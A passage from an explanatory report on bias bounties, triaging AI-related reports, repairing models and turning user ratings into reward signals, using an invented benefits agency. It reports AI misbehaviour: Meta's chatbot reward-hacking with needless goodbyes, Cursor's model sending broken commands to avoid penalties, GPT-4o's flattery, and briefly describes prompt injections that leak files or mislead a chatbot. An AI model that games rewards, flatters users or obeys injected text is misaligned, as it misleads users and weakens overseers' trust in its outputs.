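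| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | Three sets of data, one for each challenge | About $10,000 per challenge |

Twitter was the only company to offer a bounty for bias in its own tool. Built In's *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* reported that the research firm Forrester had predicted at least five large companies would introduce bias bounties in 2022. The survey covers only English sources and doesn't include what companies have done since its search ended in November 2024.

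The Defense Department's contest was the easiest to enter. People in the US had a month and a half to question a language model through a chat window, looking for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the department. They needed no coding experience. The top three entrants won $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, and everyone who passed the qualifying stage received $250. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" Hoodlet was a security professional, so dropping the coding requirement was not enough to produce a winner without a technical background. The department announced a second contest, but Kucenko and colleagues found no information about it.

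Humane Intelligence planned ten challenges. The non-profit was led by Rumman Chowdhury, whose team had run Twitter's contest. The first challenge was to improve data about three kinds of failure in language models: false statements, bias and misleading answers. Beginners identified gaps in the data and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers. Intermediate entrants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, and advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would cause a failure. The second challenge was to build models that detect extremist images. Because the material was disturbing, this challenge had no beginner level and entrants had to be adults.

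The third challenge, with the Indian Forest Service, concerned recommendations about where to plant trees. Entrants could write an essay on fairness and how people might contest a recommendation, instead of analysing data. The winners included people from ecology and sustainable development, whereas the winners of the second challenge all had quantitative backgrounds. This suggests that the form of the task affects who can win, but the evidence is weak because there were so few winners.

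Except for Twitter's and the Defense Department's, the public contests mostly asked people to build something or improve a dataset. These contests may have trained future auditors, which was part of the aim. Humane Intelligence said it wanted to "professionalize the practice of algorithmic assessment", and OECD OPSI, which collects examples of public-sector innovation, describes a similar goal for Bias Buccaneers. But Twitter's contest is the only close public precedent for an agency that wants to know whether its own model is unfair.

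### Designing a contest that doesn't neglect small groups

The Algorithmic Justice League, a US organisation that campaigns against harm from AI, published the most detailed advice in January 2022. For *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?*, Kenway, François and colleagues interviewed people who run security bounties, reviewed the literature and examined Twitter's contest, according to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022). They set out the main choices an organiser has to make. The last column applies these choices to the invented agency.

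| Choice | Options | What the agency might do |
|---|---|---|
| Whose systems | Only those of organisations that have agreed, or anyone's | Cover its own scoring model and chatbot |
| Payment | Thanks only, a reward per finding, a temporary contract or a job | Pay claimants for their time, and add prizes for findings |
| Publication | After a fixed period, by arrangement with the organisation, or never | Allow it after 90 days, without claimants' details |
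| Entry | Public or by invitation | Open it to everyone, and pay advisers to help claimants enter |
| Management | The organisation, a bounty platform or both | Ask a claimants' charity to run it, with technical help |
| Duration | Continuous or for a limited time | Run it for six weeks, so that judges can compare entries |
| Scope | Named faults only, or any fault | Accept any unfair effect, including reasons to stop scoring claims |
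| Access | Only what the public can see, or code and documents as well | Provide a copy of the model, its documentation and invented claims |

With invented claims, entrants can alter one fact at a time and see how the score changes. They can't find out how often a fault affects real people, so the agency has to check each promising entry against real claims.

The Algorithmic Justice League advises against leaving publication to a bounty platform, because the organisations that researchers criticise pay the platform. It also argues that an organisation needs "digestive systems" to assess reports and act on them. A contest that produces 30 good reports is of little use if the agency's only analyst can't review them until spring.

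Its sharpest criticism of Twitter's rubric concerns the extra points for harms that affect more users. This gives entrants a reason to ignore small groups, such as trans people, however badly a system treats them. Suppose, with invented figures, that judges multiply severity by the number of people affected:

- A confusing question on the claim form delays 2,000 of the agency's 20,000 claimants by a day. Its severity is 1, so it scores 2,000.
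- The scoring model can't match wage records under a person's former name. The agency therefore wrongly refuses 30 of the 40 trans claimants who have changed their names. The severity is 10, so the finding scores 300.

The delay wins easily. If judges instead multiply severity by the share of the group that is harmed, the delay scores 0.1 and the refusals score 7.5. But entrants could exploit this rule by searching for tiny groups in which two or three errors look like a pattern, so judges should ask for a plausible cause, such as the failed name match, as well as a high rate. The total number of people affected shouldn't decide who gets paid, though it still matters when the agency plans repairs.

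### Who should run it

The Queer in AI workshop, held at an academic conference on fairness in computing, considered more than how to improve the rubric. Six of its nine teams, each with about three to five people, discussed the risks of taking part. Someone who reports how a system mistreated them may reveal their sexuality or gender identity to people who didn't know it. Entrants also have to seek out abuse aimed at people like themselves. The teams suggested removing identifying details from reports, warning people about disturbing content, and giving newcomers a guide to protecting their privacy.

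One team wrote that "we don't want random tech companies to have ownership of this". It proposed that local youth centres look after the data, while companies supply tools but have no say in running the bounty. Participants also wanted affected communities to be able to veto a system. Dennler and colleagues conclude that bias bounties cannot be effective audits unless communities own them.

The workshop supports the warnings about privacy and distress better than it supports that conclusion. Only two teams discussed ownership and incentives. The organisers acknowledge that all the participants were conference attendees who spoke English and had enough technical knowledge to examine AI systems. Nobody compared a community-run bounty with a company-run one, and one team asked whether the same power structures would reappear in a community's own programme. Still, a company that writes the rules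 has a conflict of interest, because it can exclude the findings that would damage it most, and proof of discrimination may expose it to lawsuits.

Companies have other reasons to hesitate. Kucenko and colleagues list several from the AI scientist Lance Eliot: a bounty may look like an admission of bias, attract a flood of false reports, or reveal that the company has to rebuild or withdraw its model. Entrants might also threaten to publicise a finding unless the company pays more. Built In mentions the risk of exposing customers' data or trade secrets. Twitter's contest drew only 30-odd entries, but it lasted a week and predated the AI tools that now write bug reports in bulk.

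The benefits agency could divide the work with a claimants' charity. The charity would write the scoring rules and appoint the judges, and the agency would provide the money, the test copy of the model and a written answer to each winning entry. The agency would remain legally responsible for its decisions, so the charity could not have an absolute veto. But the charity could recommend that the agency stop scoring seasonal workers' claims, and the agency would have to reply in public, as it would to its panel of claimants.

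### Patching a model one group at a time

Human judges are slow, and the organisation must still work out how to fix the problem a winning entry finds. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a contest in which software checks each entry and repairs the model automatically. This suits models whose predictions can be marked right or wrong, so it could work for the agency's scoring model but not for most complaints about its chatbot.

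1. **Submit.** A participant sends in two things: a rule *g* that identifies a group of cases, and a model *h* that makes better predictions for that group. Requiring *h* proves that improvement is possible. Otherwise, people could claim rewards for groups on which any model would do badly, such as blurry photographs.
2. **Test.** The software runs *h* and the current model on held-out data, meaning cases that participants haven't seen. It multiplies the group's share of all cases by the fall in the group's error rate, and rejects the entry if the result is below a set threshold. Participants learn only whether it passed, which makes it harder to tailor entries to the held-out cases.
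3. **Patch.** The software adds a rule in front of the current model. If a case belongs to the group, the new system uses *h*. If not, it uses the old model.
4. **Repair.** Groups can overlap, so a patch for seasonal workers might make predictions worse for young people, whose own patch came earlier. The software checks every group it has already accepted. If an earlier version of the system was clearly better for one of them, it sends that group's cases back to that version.
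5. **Repeat.** The patched system becomes the one that the next participant has to beat.

In symbols, if *f* is the current model, the patched one is:

*f*new(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *x* is in the group, and *f*(*x*) if not

If *μ* is the group's share of all cases, then:

fall in total error = *μ* × (group's old error rate − group's new error rate)

Suppose that seasonal workers make 10% of the agency's claims and that a participant's model cuts the error rate on those claims from 30% to 15%. If the error rate for everyone else stays at 10%, the overall rate falls by 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.15) = 0.015, from 12% to 10.5%. With 20,000 claims a year, the model makes 300 fewer wrong predictions, all about seasonal workers.

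Every accepted patch lowers total error by at least a minimum amount, and error can't fall below zero, so the process has to end. For the same reason, the organiser can limit its costs in advance by paying in proportion to the fall in total error. At $5,000 per percentage point, the organiser would pay $7,500 for the seasonal workers' patch and $60,000 for removing all of the agency's 12% error.

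But the Algorithmic Justice League's objection applies to this payment rule. The same improvement for a group that makes 1% of claims would earn only $750, and it might not qualify at all. If the threshold is a fall of 0.75 points in total error, no improvement for a group of that size with a 30% error rate could qualify, because even a perfect model for that group would reduce total error by only 0.3 points. An agency using this method would need a separate prize for small groups and more held-out cases from each of them.

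The protection in step 4 also covers only groups that someone has submitted. In the researchers' experiment on predicting income in Oregon, patches for young and middle-aged people significantly raised the error rate for a group made up mainly of Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, for whom nobody had yet submitted a patch.

The paper's mathematical guarantees require hundreds of millions of held-out cases to judge 1,000 entries with a one-point margin and 95% confidence. That is a worst-case figure, designed to hold however cleverly participants exploit the results. For a single entry, 400 held-out claims from seasonal workers would be plenty to tell a 15-point improvement from chance. A small agency could accept a few dozen entries and test each finalist on fresh claims.

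Globus-Harris and colleagues tried the method in an undergraduate class, where 83 students in 36 teams worked to improve predictions made from US census data. Nearly all the most successful teams combined automated searches with their own ideas about which groups to examine, and they did better than teams that relied on algorithms alone. One of the best teams cut the error rate from 27.96% to 16.68% in 15 patches.

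That result is less impressive than it looks, because the team's first two patches, one for men and one for women, covered the whole dataset and so replaced the original model. Those two patches produced 97% of the improvement, and the other 13 lowered total error by only 0.3 points. The class also left out the safeguard in step 2 and showed students the error rates on the held-out data, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. The last accepted group contained 0.09% of cases. The trial shows that students could use the tools, but not that a public contest would find important discrimination in a good model.

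The method's main limitation is that its held-out cases come from the same data as the rest. If the agency's records include few seasonal workers, or only those with unusually simple claims, the model may look accurate for those workers but fail for seasonal workers missing from the records. A participant who knows this cannot prove it, because the software has no suitable cases for testing a better model. If the records lack a fact that matters, such as whether a job is seasonal, participants may be unable to build a better model from them. If a group's error rate stays high after many people have tried to improve its predictions, this suggests that the agency needs to collect better data about that group.

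Past decisions can be misleading too. If caseworkers have wrongly refused seasonal workers for years and the agency uses those refusals as the right answers, a model that also refuses them will score well, and the software will reject a fairer model as less accurate. Before opening such a contest, the agency should ask experienced caseworkers to review a random sample of old claims, including refusals that nobody appealed. It should then use their corrected decisions as the held-out data.

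## Sorting reports and deciding what to fix

The fictional benefits agency can receive a contest entry, a claimant's phone call and a researcher's report of a leaked file in a single week. The same few people have to decide which to deal with first.

### Seven steps from inbox to reply

Suppose 30 items arrive in one week. Someone reads each item on the day it arrives and acts at once if a person is about to lose their home or their personal details are exposed. Staff forward the eight items that are questions, such as "When will I be paid?", and triage the other 22.

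1. **Remove duplicates.** Six items repeat a fault that someone else has reported, which leaves 16. Staff link the copies to the first report and keep everyone's contact details. A bounty usually pays only the first reporter, but every claimant who got the wrong answer may need her own case put right.
2. **Reproduce the fault.** Staff confirm nine of the 16 from the stored technical records. In four, the chatbot was right and the claimant was mistaken. The last three stay open as "not reproduced", because a few attempts will usually miss a fault that appears once in a hundred.
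3. **Group by cause.** The nine confirmed reports have only five causes. Three of them concern deadlines, documents and office hours, and nothing in their wording connects them, but the technical records show that the chatbot used the same old leaflet each time.
4. **Rate severity.** Staff judge how badly the fault could hurt one person, before they look at the reporter's own rating. In Elastic's *Agents vs. agents*, a software company's account of how it sorts security reports, the biggest source of wrong decisions is accepting the reporter's framing.
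5. **Assign an owner.** This is one named person with the power to change the faulty part. If the fault lies with the vendor, someone at the agency still has to chase it.
6. **Set deadlines.** Each fault needs one date for stopping the harm and a later one for repairing the cause.
7. **Reply.** curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, from the team behind a widely used data-transfer tool, is a good model. A member of the security team confirms that a human has seen the report, and the team explains any rejection.

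### A ranking rule and where it fails

A common way to rank faults is to multiply three numbers:

priority = severity × people exposed × likelihood

At the agency, severity runs from 1 for an annoyance to 10 for losing a home or having private records leak. "People exposed" means everyone who could meet the fault in a year, and likelihood is the chance that it harms any one of them in that time. The figures for these three reports are invented:

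| Report | Severity | People exposed | Likelihood | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants read "pending" as "approved" | 2 | 20,000 | 25% | 10,000 |
| The scoring model can't match wage records under a former name, so the agency refuses the claim | 10 | 40 | 75% | 300 |
| A typed instruction makes the chatbot show another claimant's file | 10 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 200 |

The rule is useful for ordinary faults, because without it staff tend to start with whoever complained loudest. Here it ranks a confusing word above 30 wrongful refusals and a data leak. The refusals would need a severity of 333 to match the confusing word's score, but the scale stops at 10. The leak's low score depends on a guess that hardly anyone will type the instruction. If someone posts it online and the likelihood rises to 50%, the score rises from 200 to 100,000.

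The agency therefore needs two overrides:

- **Rare grave harm.** If a confirmed fault could cost someone their home, health or safety, or reveal their records, staff act the same day whatever the score.
- **Small groups.** If a fault seriously harms at least a tenth of an identifiable group and has a plausible cause, staff treat it as high priority, however small the group.

With the overrides, staff act on both the leak and the name fault the same day. They cut off the chatbot's access to claimants' files. Caseworkers start matching wage records under former names by hand that day because a wrongly refused claimant could lose her home. Meanwhile, the analysts repair the model and look for people already refused. The second override would make the name fault a high priority even if nobody's home were at risk. "Pending" ranks last, but the web team can reword it in an hour and has no reason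 to wait. The ranking should determine which problems get the analysts' scarce time, but it shouldn't delay easy repairs.

Staff may be tempted to rate every fault as grave. Anyone who makes an override should put their name to it and give a written reason. If more than about a quarter of confirmed faults have an override, the agency should tighten the criteria.

### How AI-written reports changed the work in 2026

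Triage of security reports became much harder in 2026. HackerOne had its busiest quarter on record between July and September. CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026) puts the increase at 22% over the previous quarter and 130% over a year earlier. In *Navigating the AI Wave*, HackerOne's head of operations, Lee, dates the surge to February, when more advanced AI models came out. The surge was larger in public programmes than in private ones, and larger still in programmes that cover open-source code, partly because several researchers were running AI scanners over the same code and reporting the same flaws.

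Wordfence's *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that submissions to the WordPress security company had risen 453% since October 2025. The share of reports whose senders said they had used AI rose from 16% to about 66%. Wordfence pays the same whether or not researchers use AI, so they had little reason to lie about using it.

Submissions to the bounty platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled during three weeks in March, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Google complained that month of similar reports to its open-source bounty (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*). Some contained invented explanations of how to trigger a flaw, and others identified real coding mistakes in places that an attacker could never reach. Google began to demand stronger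 proof for some reports and stopped paying for certain minor flaws.

Those measures weren't enough, and on 1 October Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through that bounty. It said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Poireault (2026), in *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*, notes that Google still accepts reports about the software supply chain and that its other bounties remain open. Google expects to give an update on the pause in early 2027.

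The curl project's problem changed from junk reports to too many good ones. Its creator, Daniel Stenberg, ended the project's bounty on 1 February because of junk submissions. By April, according to his post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the junk had gone, but reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. About 15% to 16% of them described confirmed vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI tools became common. Ending the payments may have stopped the junk, but AI tools were improving in the same months, so it's unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed.

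Credible reports take longer to deal with than obvious nonsense. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Stenberg described getting more than one long, detailed report a day and working longer hours than ever. The project then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, and in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) he called the pause "fine". But an agency whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent could not stop accepting reports for a month.

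Fixing flaws can limit a team more than sorting reports does. A team that already has more confirmed flaws than it can fix would not benefit from a better junk filter. The Internet Bug Bounty, which had rewarded people for finding flaws in shared open-source software since 2012, stopped taking submissions in March. It had spent 80% of its payments on finding flaws and 20% on supporting repairs. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports HackerOne's argument that AI-assisted discovery had made that balance wrong.

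### Automatic triage and its error rates

Elastic has published the most detailed figures. It received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and built a triage system on Anthropic's Claude. The system works as follows:

1. An analysis decides whether the report describes a real flaw, who could realistically exploit it, and whether that would give them anything they don't already have.
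2. A separate review forms its own view of the report before it sees the analysis. If the two fundamentally disagree, the report goes straight to an engineer.
3. If the analysis recommends it, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine that shuts down after 30 minutes.
4. An engineer reads the results and makes the final decision.

A typical report costs about $2 to process this way, whereas a senior engineer would spend 30 to 60 minutes on it. In a test on 764 past reports, the system's assessments matched those of Elastic's staff 85% of the time.

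That figure is less reassuring than it sounds. If staff had rejected 85% of those reports, a program that rejected everything would have done equally well. For a sample of 300, Elastic also gives the system's precision, which is the share of the reports it would accept that staff had accepted. Precision was 68% and agreement was 84%. The missing figure is the share of valid reports that the system would reject. If *v* is the share of the sample that was valid, *A* the agreement and *P* the precision, then:

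share of valid reports missed = 1 − *P*(*v* + *A* − 1) / (*v*(2*P* − 1))

The system missed about 12% of the valid reports if 30% of the sample was valid, and about 62% if 20% was valid. Elastic tuned its rules on its whole history of more than 3,300 reports, so the 764 may include some that were used to tune them. The company plans to publish results from live use once it has enough.

Other claimed rates are harder to interpret. Bugcrowd says its model identifies critical vulnerabilities with 98% accuracy, but if only 1% of reports were critical, a model that never flagged any would be 99% accurate. HackenProof, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, handles 70% of submissions without a human and is aiming for 85% by the end of the year, but CoinLab gives no error rate for this automated handling. It is safer to start as HackerOne does, by automatically closing only clear-cut cases such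 as duplicates and spam.

An AI system also needs information about what counts as correct behaviour. Many of the supposed flaws that people report to Elastic are features working as designed, and Splunk, another software company, likewise argues that product knowledge makes AI triage useful. Kara Sprague of HackerOne told Zorz that AI is less reliable when a weakness depends on how an organisation operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. The agency's system would need the correct deadlines, which are 30 days for an appeal and 60 days for replacing a lost payment card.

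To measure missed reports, the agency can have someone read a random sample of the AI's rejections without knowing what the AI decided. If a sample of 300 contains no valid reports, at most about 1% of all rejections are wrong, with 95% confidence. Each language and type of problem needs its own sample. Elastic found that its 300-report sample masked failures in whole categories, including reports of one type of website attack, which the system rejected too readily.

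Reports can also contain text written to manipulate the AI, such as an instruction to rate the flaw as critical. Elastic's AI cannot contact researchers, approve a payment or access the password for the company's HackerOne account. The agency should restrict its own system in the same way and block its access to claimants' files.

### What a flood costs

As an invented example, suppose a bounty programme larger than the agency's receives 1,000 submissions a year. Each takes 45 minutes to check, which costs $75 at $100 an hour, and the organisation pays 50 awards of $1,000 each.

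cost per valid finding = average award + cost of checking one submission × submissions per valid finding

This gives $1,000 + $75 × 20, or $2,500. If submissions triple but valid ones do not, staff check 60 submissions for every valid finding, and the cost rises to $5,500. Now suppose that an AI filter costs $2 per submission and rejects 2,100 of the 3,000:

| Arrangement | Checking | Awards | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
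|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 submissions, checked by staff | $75,000 | $50,000 | 50 | $2,500 |
| 3,000 submissions, checked by staff | $225,000 | $50,000 | 50 | $5,500 |
| 3,000, with a filter that loses no valid ones | $73,500 | $50,000 | 50 | $2,470 |
| 3,000, with a filter that loses 10 valid ones | $73,500 | $40,000 | 40 | $2,838 |
| 3,000, with a filter and 10 minutes of staff time on each rejection | $108,500 | $50,000 | 50 | $3,170 |

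The filter that loses ten valid findings has the lowest total cost, because the organisation doesn't pay for flaws it never hears about. But those ten flaws are still in the system, and an attacker may find them. Spending $35,000 to have a person check every rejection for ten minutes is reasonable if the flaws could expose people's records and ten minutes is long enough to catch the mistakes.

### Whom each remedy shuts out

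Organisations can also try to reduce the number of reports they receive. In July, GitHub (2026) split its bounty into a public programme and an invitation-only one, and promised invited researchers faster replies and higher rewards. Researchers without a good enough record on HackerOne can send up to four reports to the public programme while they build that record. GitHub had already started to require a working demonstration that a flaw does harm. It welcomes research done with AI if the researcher has checked the result.

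Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, suspended payments in April. It accepts only reports that people have verified by hand and can support with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. The Solana software project Firedancer reportedly requires anyone seeking a reward to destroy one Solana coin, worth about $71 in late November, for each report.

| Remedy | What it deters | Whom it may shut out |
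|---|---|---|
| Limit on newcomers' reports | People who send hundreds | Beginners whose first few attempts fail |
| Deposit or fee | Anyone who sends reports without checking them | People with no money to risk, including most benefit claimants |
| Reputation or invitation | New accounts that only run automated tools | A charity adviser who will find one flaw in her life |
| Required proof | Theoretical or invented flaws | People who can't code, and anyone reporting a fault too rare to show on demand |
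| AI filter | Duplicates and obvious junk | People who write unclearly or in another language, and those with a new kind of flaw |
| No payment | People who send junk in the hope of money | Researchers who can't afford to work for nothing |

Requiring proof is the best first step for the agency's bounty, because it tests the report rather than the person submitting it. Staff should help people who can't produce the proof themselves, and should investigate any credible warning that claimants' files are exposed, even without proof. If the agency also needs to limit reports, it should cap how many unresolved ones each person can have, and lift the cap for anyone whose report proves valid.

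None of these restrictions should apply to the complaint form or to appeals. A claimant who sends five badly written messages about a refusal may be desperate, and she has no reason to build a reputation on HackerOne before complaining.

### What an auditor should ask for

Outsiders know little about how well AI companies answer reports. Frik and colleagues checked whether products had a feedback channel, and Cooper and Zafiroglu asked users whether OpenAI had replied to them. Neither study measured how long companies take to fix faults or how often they reject valid reports.

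An auditor with access to an organisation's records can ask for four things:

| Record | What to calculate | What can make it look better than it is |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reply | The median and the slowest tenth, up to the first reply from a person | Counting automatic acknowledgements |
| Time to repair | Days until the harm stopped and days until the cause was gone, for each level of severity | Leaving out faults that are still open |
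| Share reopened | Closed reports that staff had to open again | Logging a returning fault as a new one |
| Reasons for rejection | Shares that were duplicates, mistaken, not reproduced, out of scope or spam | Using one label, such as "not applicable", for all of them |

Leaving out open faults can make repairs look much faster than they are. Suppose the agency repaired six serious faults in 10 days each and has left four others open for 200 days so far. The average for the repaired faults is 10 days, but if the auditor includes the open ones at their present age, it is 86 days and still rising.

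Out-of-scope reports also need their own label, because they may still describe a real problem. GitHub generally treats a prompt injection as the user's responsibility if the user chose to give the AI tool the text containing it. That may be a sensible limit on what a bounty pays for. But if a claimant pastes a scam letter into the agency's chatbot and gets false advice because of instructions hidden in the letter, the claimant still needs help, and someone at the agency should be responsible for the fault.

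Finally, the auditor should pick 30 rejected reports at random and have someone who knows the rules judge them again without seeing the original decisions. If three deserved action, the best estimate is that 10% of rejections were wrong. The true share could be from about 2% to 27%, so the auditor should draw a larger sample.

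## Turning feedback into a change in the model or product

Once staff have confirmed a fault and assigned it to someone, that person has to decide what to change. Repairs can take anywhere from an hour to months, so a slow repair often needs a quick fix to stop the harm in the meantime.

### Seven kinds of repair

The times in this table are rough estimates for an organisation like the invented benefits agency.

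| Repair | Speed | Reach | Side effects | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Hours | Every conversation, though the model may not always follow them | Answers on unrelated topics can change | Restore the old text |
| Filter | Hours to days | Any answer that the filter recognises | It blocks some good answers, as ChatGPT's block on certain names did | Switch it off |
| Reference source | About a day, if the agency owns it | Questions for which the chatbot retrieves that document | Other answers that draw on the document change too | Restore the old document |
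| Interface | Days to weeks | Everyone who sees the screen | Regular users have to relearn it, and the number of reports may change | Easy, but people have to relearn it again |
| Decision threshold | Minutes to alter, weeks to check | Claims that score near the line | Fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other | Easy for new claims, but staff must reopen old ones |
| Retraining | Weeks to months | Everything the model does | Any answer or score can change | Possible only if someone kept the old version |
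| Withdrawal | A day if a replacement is ready, otherwise months | Everyone who relies on the system | People also lose what worked | Depends on whether the fault is gone |

The effect of a chatbot's instructions is easy to underestimate because changing them only takes editing text. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how the company instructed its coding assistant in April 2026 to keep final answers under about 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After users complained that the assistant had got worse, engineers removed its instructions one line at a time and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop caused by the word limit, and Anthropic withdrew it four days after release.

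Changing a default setting can reach far more people than telling them about the setting. In March, Anthropic reduced how much the assistant reasoned by default because users complained of long waits. Users then complained that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices explaining how to change the setting, but most people kept the default, and after about five weeks the company reversed the reduction.

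A decision threshold matters only for systems that produce a score. In an invented example, caseworkers normally refuse claims scoring below 50, and the agency lowers the threshold to 45. Of the 1,000 claims a year that score from 45 to 49, 600 are eligible, so the change prevents 600 wrong refusals and causes 400 wrong payments. It does little for seasonal workers if the model gives most of the eligible ones a score of about 35. To help them, the analysts have to retrain the model to treat uneven wages differently.

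Retraining has the widest reach of any repair and is the hardest to confine. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a harmless example. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal habits and found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the model's launch. Staff later traced the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". OpenAI applied the reward only when training the model for that personality, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the personality.

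OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the goblins. Harmful behaviour can spread in a similar way. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) cites experiments in which further training on a narrow set of unsafe examples made models harmful or deceptive on other subjects too.

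### How ratings become a reward signal

Before retraining a model on ratings, a developer has to turn them into a reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely than others. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains how a team at Meta did this.

1. **Choose a signal.** They used the heart emoji that people can attach to an answer from Meta's chatbot. People who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week.
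2. **Collect examples.** Each of a million examples contained a conversation, the chatbot's answer, and a 1 if the user had given it a heart or a 0 if not. Only about one answer in 1,000 gets a heart, so the team raised the share in the examples to one in ten.
3. **Train a reward model.** This second model learns to predict the probability that an answer will get a heart. It can then score answers that no user has ever seen.
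4. **Add other rewards.** Two more reward models scored helpfulness and safety, using judgements from paid annotators.
5. **Train the chatbot.** The chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model picked the best, and training made answers like it more likely. A penalty kept the chatbot from drifting too far from its original behaviour.
6. **Test it on users.** Meta randomly assigned people to one of three versions, which differed only in how much weight training had given to hearts.

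The second step treats silence as disapproval, although most people who gave no heart had probably just moved on. Even so, the reward model was good at predicting what users would do. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. What the extra hearts cost is another matter:

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
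|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise means about 13 hearts per 10,000 answers instead of 10. The smaller rise could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%, and the true range is probably wider because this one treats messages from the same person as independent. The paper's introduction describes the improvement as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

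The goodbyes were reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" in the training examples were twice as likely as others to have one. The version with the highest weight began ending conversations for no reason, and in one case it repeatedly said goodbye to someone typing gibberish. Han and colleagues also found that the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

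A small weight on approval can be enough to make a false answer win. Suppose training uses this rule:

total reward = accuracy score + *w* × predicted approval

Suppose a claimant who has missed the 30-day deadline asks whether she can still appeal, and each answer's total score is its accuracy plus *w* times its approval. In this invented example, the true answer, that she can't, scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 for approval. The false answer, that she has 60 days, scores 0 for accuracy and 0.9 for approval, so it gets the higher total only if *w* is above 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If the accuracy grader has no information about the rule and gives the true answer 0.6 and the false one 0.5, that threshold falls to 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14.

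### Why approval differs from quality

People like being told that they are right. In one of two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that was set either to take their side or not to. People who talked to the flattering version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. They were also about 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment measured intentions straight after the chat, so it doesn't show what people later did.

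*Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in over 500,000 rated conversations with Claude. Conversations that an AI classifier flagged because they risked distorting people's beliefs, values or actions got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did conversations in which the person seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average when the person had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret. This matters to the benefits agency because a claimant who believes the wrong deadline has no reason for regret until her appeal arrives late.

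These comparisons can't show how the same people would have rated a better answer. Biased ratings also don't necessarily bias the model. The same paper tested a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, on 360 artificial prompts. Selecting the answers it scored highest neither reduced the harmful kind nor increased it much.

Feedback is a better guide when users soon find out whether an answer worked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its model on programmers' reactions as often as every five hours. Each new version must pass tests before release. In an A/B test, the model's edits stayed in programmers' code 2.28% more often, and programmers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

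Cursor's model still learned to cheat. Engineers had been discarding examples in which the model sent a broken command to a tool, so it learned to avoid bad scores by sending one when it was likely to fail at a task. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers changed how they scored both behaviours. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done. That is plausible for programmers, who usually give feedback on an edit within an hour, but much less so for someone asking about an appeal.

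### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User feedback probably helped cause the sycophancy in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and then helped expose it. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

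The update then generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests. In A/B tests, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, but those tests relied partly on the same kind of ratings that had been used in training. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

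OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Users posted examples, and by Sunday OpenAI's own monitoring, which included user feedback, had convinced staff that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the model's instructions to reduce the harm until they could restore the previous version. They began restoring it on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

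OpenAI promised several changes to how it releases models:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unreliable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
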